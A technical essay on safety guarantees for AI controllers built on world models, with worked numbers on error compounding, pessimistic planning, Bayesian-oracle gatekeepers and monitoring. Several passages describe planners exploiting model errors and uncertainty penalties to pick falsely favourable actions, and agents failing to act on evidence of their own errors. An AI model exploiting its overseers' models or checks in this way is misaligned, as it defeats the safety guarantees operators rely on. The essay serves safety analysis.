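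The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a serious reversal becomes possible. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. A reversal counts as serious if the model prefers one controller by more than m and reality prefers the other by more than m. None can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

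[(1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ)]/2.

The effective horizon is 10 steps if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. For m = 1 and δ = 1%, the limit is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends the limit only to 101 steps.

### Pessimistic planning and its limits

The most common defence is to make the planner pessimistic where the model is uncertain. Engineers often train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two well-known methods from 2020. MOReL discourages the controller from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward.

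Suppose the model predicts the results of 900 of the 1,000 equally good actions well, with σ = 0.1 °C, and the other 100 poorly, with σ = 1 °C. Without a penalty, the planner is almost certain to choose a poorly predicted action, whose predicted temperature is about 2.5 °C too low. If the planner adds 3σ to each predicted temperature, it chooses a well-predicted action nearly nine times in ten, and the model's prediction for it is typically about 0.3 °C too low. If σ were the same for all 1,000 actions, the penalty would raise every prediction equally and wouldn't change the planner's choice.

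If the penalty is at least as large as the model's real error for every action, the penalized prediction can never be too favourable. But nobody can verify this for untried actions. Models trained on the same data can all make the same error. If none of them includes damage to a battery's cells, for example, their predictions won't differ over it. The planner can then exploit the uncertainty estimate too, by finding actions where the penalty is too small.

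Another defense is to stay close to known data. If a controller never takes an action in any state more than three times as often as the data did, its average error is at most three times the error in tests. This guarantee covers only the average. The engineer also has to limit how often the system visits each state, which depends on the real world as well as on the controller. The guarantee also fails if people change their behavior, because the old data then describe a different system.

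*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) argues that pessimism, by avoiding uncertain regions, gives up much of a world model's main benefit, which is its ability to predict beyond its data. RENEW instead repairs the model by asking people which of two imagined rollouts looks more realistic, since most people can tell that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall. It concentrates these questions where several models disagree. In simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about randomly chosen places.

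In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules stood in for the human judges, who would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct only obvious violations of physics, and a person could not see a subtler error, such as a predicted line temperature that is 2 °C too low.

Other researchers keep the unreliable rollouts but reduce their effect on training. *HaWMPO* (2026) does this for imagined rollouts that it estimates are unrealistic. On simulated robot tasks, this raised the average success rate from 48.7% before training in the world model to 63.7%. An earlier method that relies more on the rollouts reached 56.8%. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends combining pessimism with carefully chosen rollout lengths, fresh real data and independent physical tests.

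An engineer can also measure the error that selection causes. The gatekeeper could start with a limit of 80 °C instead of 90 °C, and the engineer could compare predicted and actual temperatures for approved actions only. If the model underestimates temperatures by 3 °C on average, the engineer will see the error within a few dozen actions, while the line is still well below its real limit. The engineer would have to repeat the test after raising the limit, retraining the AI or letting it search more actions, because each change can lead the AI to different errors in the model.

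## What many verified steps add up to as one guarantee

A gatekeeper checks one action at a time, but a company that lets an AI run a battery for a year needs to know the risk for the whole year. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example of such a claim, that there is at most a 1% chance that a subsystem gets hotter than 15 °C "over the course of its operation". The simplest way to calculate a bound like this is with a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most p, then a run of n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ.

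| Per-step probability p | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 105,120 steps (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a 37% guarantee over 1,000 steps. The figures in the table are lower limits, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. The battery may be much safer than these figures, but p alone isn't enough to establish that.

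Acting less often wouldn't help much. If the battery acted once an hour instead of every five minutes, n would fall from 105,120 to 8,760, but each step would last twelve times as long and probably carry about twelve times the risk.

### When the formula holds

The chance of getting through a run is the chance of getting through the first step, times the chance of getting through the second after surviving the first, and so on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write this as

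(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ),

where λₜ is the chance of failing at step t given no earlier failure. If none of these chances exceeds p, the product is at least (1 − p)ⁿ. The steps don't have to be independent.

Tests, however, usually measure the share of all steps at which the model is wrong. If an engineer knows only that each step's overall risk of error is at most p, the risks could add up in full, so the engineer can guarantee only that the model is right at all n steps with probability at least 1 − np.

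Suppose a run has two steps, and a coin toss beforehand decides which one the model will get wrong. Each step then has a risk of 1/2, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a safe run. The true chance is 0, as 1 − np correctly gives, because one of the two steps always fails. The formula is wrong here because a success at step 1 makes a failure at step 2 certain. Wear can have the same effect. If a part is sure to break during its first 1,000 actions and is equally likely to break at any of them, each action has a risk of 0.1%. The formula gives a 37% chance that a run of 1,000 actions is safe, but the true chance is again 0.

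For strong guarantees, (1 − p)ⁿ and 1 − np are almost equal. With p at one in a million and 10,000 steps, the first is 99.005% and the second is 99%. An engineer who needs a guarantee that strong gives up only 0.005 percentage points by using 1 − np.

A shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the data sheet for a power line gives the wrong temperature limit, and that the model is wrong at every step if it does and never wrong otherwise. Each step then has a 0.1% risk of error, and so does the whole run, whether it lasts ten steps or a million. Putting 0.1% into the formula would greatly overstate the run's risk. However, a company with 1,000 batteries on such lines would have a 0.1% chance of losing all of them at once.

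Errors by AI agents seem to cluster in this way. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no errors. But this evidence is about agents' mistakes, and a gatekeeper's model may err in a different pattern.

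### Running the model beside the world

When the model gives probabilities, p is defined by how much they overlap with the real ones. Suppose the model predicts that a warm line stays warm with probability 90% and cools with probability 10%. In reality, it stays warm with probability 89.9%, cools with probability 10%, and becomes hot with probability 0.1%. The two sets of probabilities overlap by 99.9%.

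We can draw the next states of the model and the world together, so that they match as often as possible. With probability 99.9% both get the same state. Otherwise the real line becomes hot while the modelled one stays warm. Mathematicians call this joint draw a *coupling*. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) uses δ for the probability that the two states differ, which is 0.1% here.

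If δ is large enough to cover every state and action, the model and the world match for all n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, as in Lobel and Parr's overlap argument. Whenever they match and the modelled run is safe, the real run is safe too. So

chance that the real run is safe ≥ chance that the modelled run is safe − [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ].

Here δ takes the place of p. It also meets the formula's condition about earlier steps, because it holds in every state a successful run could have reached.

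Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a bound of this form. They showed that no smaller bound holds in general by comparing a model that never reaches a certain state with a world that has a small, fixed chance of reaching it at every step. They also tried the bound on an invented holiday resort, using a simplified model to estimate the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. The model gave 36.54%, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.3 percentage points, and the exact answer was 36.58%.

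Another of their results limits how well an observer can detect a small δ. If a run is equally likely to have come from the model or the world, someone who watches it can guess which correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus half the bound. If δ is one in a million, that limit is 50.5% after 10,000 steps.

### When the model is always slightly wrong

The bound is useless for many simple machines. If a line is certain to reach 80.1 °C and the model predicts 80.0 °C with certainty, the two have no outcome in common. δ is then 1 and the guarantee is 0%, although an error of a tenth of a degree is harmless. The bound improves as random variation increases. If both temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, δ is about 38%, and with a standard deviation of 1 °C it is about 4%.

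*Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) solves this by treating the model and the world as matched when they are within a chosen distance of each other. The verifier must then leave a safety margin of that size. δ becomes the chance per step that the gap exceeds the margin. The guarantee falls by 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ⁺¹, where the extra step covers the starting state.

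Suppose the line's growth factor L is 0.8 and the model's one-step error never exceeds 0.1 °C. The gap then never exceeds 0.5 °C, by the earlier recursion. The gatekeeper can lower its limit from 90 °C to 89.5 °C, and δ is 0, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows.

Random disturbances usually have no such hard limit. Suppose instead that the model's only error is that it leaves out a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The engineer has to choose how large a disturbance to allow for.

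| Largest disturbance allowed for | Margin needed | Chance of a larger one, per step | Loss from a one-year guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 °C | 4 °C | 6 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1.0 °C | 5 °C | 6 in 10 million | 5.8% |
| 1.2 °C | 6 °C | 2 in 1 billion | 0.02% |

Adding two degrees of margin turns a worthless guarantee into a strong one, so a long run can be covered with little extra margin. But the last row relies on an estimate that a certain disturbance occurs about once in 5,000 years, and nobody has measured how often such disturbances happen.

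### How much evidence a small p needs

If the true risk per trial is p, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below p, an engineer needs about 3/p trials without a failure, which is enough to bring this chance down to 5%. For a risk of one in a million, that is three million trials, or about 28 years of battery actions. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 4.7 million in total.

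Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the same test, so the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

A 99% guarantee over n steps requires p to be about 0.01/n, and showing that p is this small takes about 300n trials without a failure. An engineer would need 300 years of failure-free operation to guarantee one year. Treating each year as a single trial gives the same answer, so dividing the run into steps saves no testing. Running three hundred batteries at once could produce the data in a year, but their trials wouldn't be independent because they would share software and much of the same weather. The result would also apply only while the AI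 kept choosing similar actions, since a change in its behavior can change p.

Engineers can also reach a p of one in a million by combining two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 steps, because the failure rates of independent safeguards multiply. Testing each one takes only about 3,000 trials, but the combined figure then depends on the two failing independently. If a shared sensor disables both once in 100,000 steps, the combined risk is at least ten times the intended one in a million, and a few thousand trials would probably not reveal it. Testing the pair directly would again take three million trials.

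I think this means testing alone can't support most year-long guarantees. To justify a p of one in ten million, engineers have to rely mainly on evidence other than failure counts, such as a physical limit on how fast a line can heat up.

### Paying for uncertainty once

In the data-sheet example, the company was unsure which of two models was right, and this added the same 0.1% to a run of any length. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem.

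The gatekeeper starts with a list of theories, each a complete probabilistic model of how the data will unfold. Each theory has a starting probability, its *prior*. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated probability is called the *posterior*.

The true theory can lose probability for a while by chance. Bengio and colleagues limit this loss by proving that 1 divided by the theory's posterior never rises on average from one step to the next. A gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets also doesn't rise on average, so a gambler who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. By Ville's inequality, which uses the same reasoning, the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior.

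If the true theory has a prior of 10%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.5%. The gatekeeper can therefore keep every theory with a posterior of at least 0.5%, and approve an action only if the risk of harm is below some threshold C under all of them. (The paper's own rule keeps slightly more theories.) With at least 95% probability, the true risk is then below C for every action the gatekeeper ever approves. The 5% chance of failure covers the whole run, however long it lasts. The data don't have to be independent, and a theory can include how people respond to the AI.

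The theorem limits the risk of each action, but these risks add up over a run. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause harm in about 93% of runs. If C is the risk limit for each action, the risk for a run of n actions is at most 5% + nC. To add no more than 1% over 10,000 actions, C can be at most one in a million, and the gatekeeper must block any action whose risk is higher than that under even one surviving theory.

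A risk threshold that keeps shrinking can cover a run of any length. According to *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026), an endless run has some chance of never failing only if the step risks add up to a finite total and no single step is certain to fail. For instance, the gatekeeper could allow a risk of 0.01/(t(t + 1)) at step t, which adds up to 1% over an endless run. That would allow a risk of 0.5% for the first action but only about one in a trillion for the last action of the battery's first year. The gatekeeper would probably be blocking nearly every action long before then.

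The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when it isn't, using a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails. As the tosses come in, the gatekeeper becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the paper, argues that checking whether the list contains the truth amounts to checking the world model, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. The critique is right about systems that act in the open world. For a power line with known physics and a few unknown constants, an engineer could reasonably argue that some theory on the list is close enough, but the theorem doesn't cover a theory that is only close.

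A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it makes the gatekeeper reject more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a payoff above a certain level causes an explosion. The 1,024 theories began equally likely, so the 95% guarantee requires keeping every theory with a posterior above about one in 20,000. With very low cut-offs, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. With high cut-offs, explosions were frequent, and the gatekeeper usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions while still overestimating the risk of most others.

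With only 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posteriors exactly. A realistic list would be far too long, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the posteriors with neural networks. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors, including errors that the agent might learn to exploit.

### What corrections and fallbacks change

Re-grounding keeps p from rising during the run. A fallback lowers p, because harm then requires both the model to be wrong and the fallback to fail. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps and the fallback fails in one of every 1,000 such cases, p is one in a million, and the one-year guarantee rises from almost zero to 90%. This calculation requires the fallback's failure rate when the model is wrong, which may be much higher than its failure rate in ordinary tests.

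Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a simple calculation. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. The table extends their calculation to 1,000 steps and to the fastest possible recovery.

| Chance per step of correcting an error | Runs that survive 100 steps | Runs that survive 1,000 steps |
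|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | about 0 |
| 25% | 64% | 1% |
| 95% | 87% | 23% |

In the last row, each error either causes a failure at the next step or is corrected at that step. Most runs still fail within 1,000 steps, because each new error has a 5% chance of causing a failure.

A measurement lowers p only if the system acts on it. The same researchers had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

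Monitoring also can't prevent harm that is irreversible by the time anyone can detect it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers irreversible events that arrive at a fixed rate Λ. The chance of at least one in a period T is 1 − exp(−ΛT), however many monitors there are. At an average of one event per 10,000 actions, that chance is 63% over 10,000 actions. This follows almost directly from the assumption that monitors don't affect the rate, but it shows that a safeguard has to lower the rate to help. A compulsory delay before a large payment goes out does this by giving someone time to cancel the payment.

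Renewing a short guarantee doesn't stop risk from growing with the number of steps, n, either. Twelve monthly guarantees of 99% give about 89% for the year, and a 99% guarantee for the year would need about 99.92% each month. Renewal does let the operator stop after a month in which the model did badly and avoid the risk of the remaining months.
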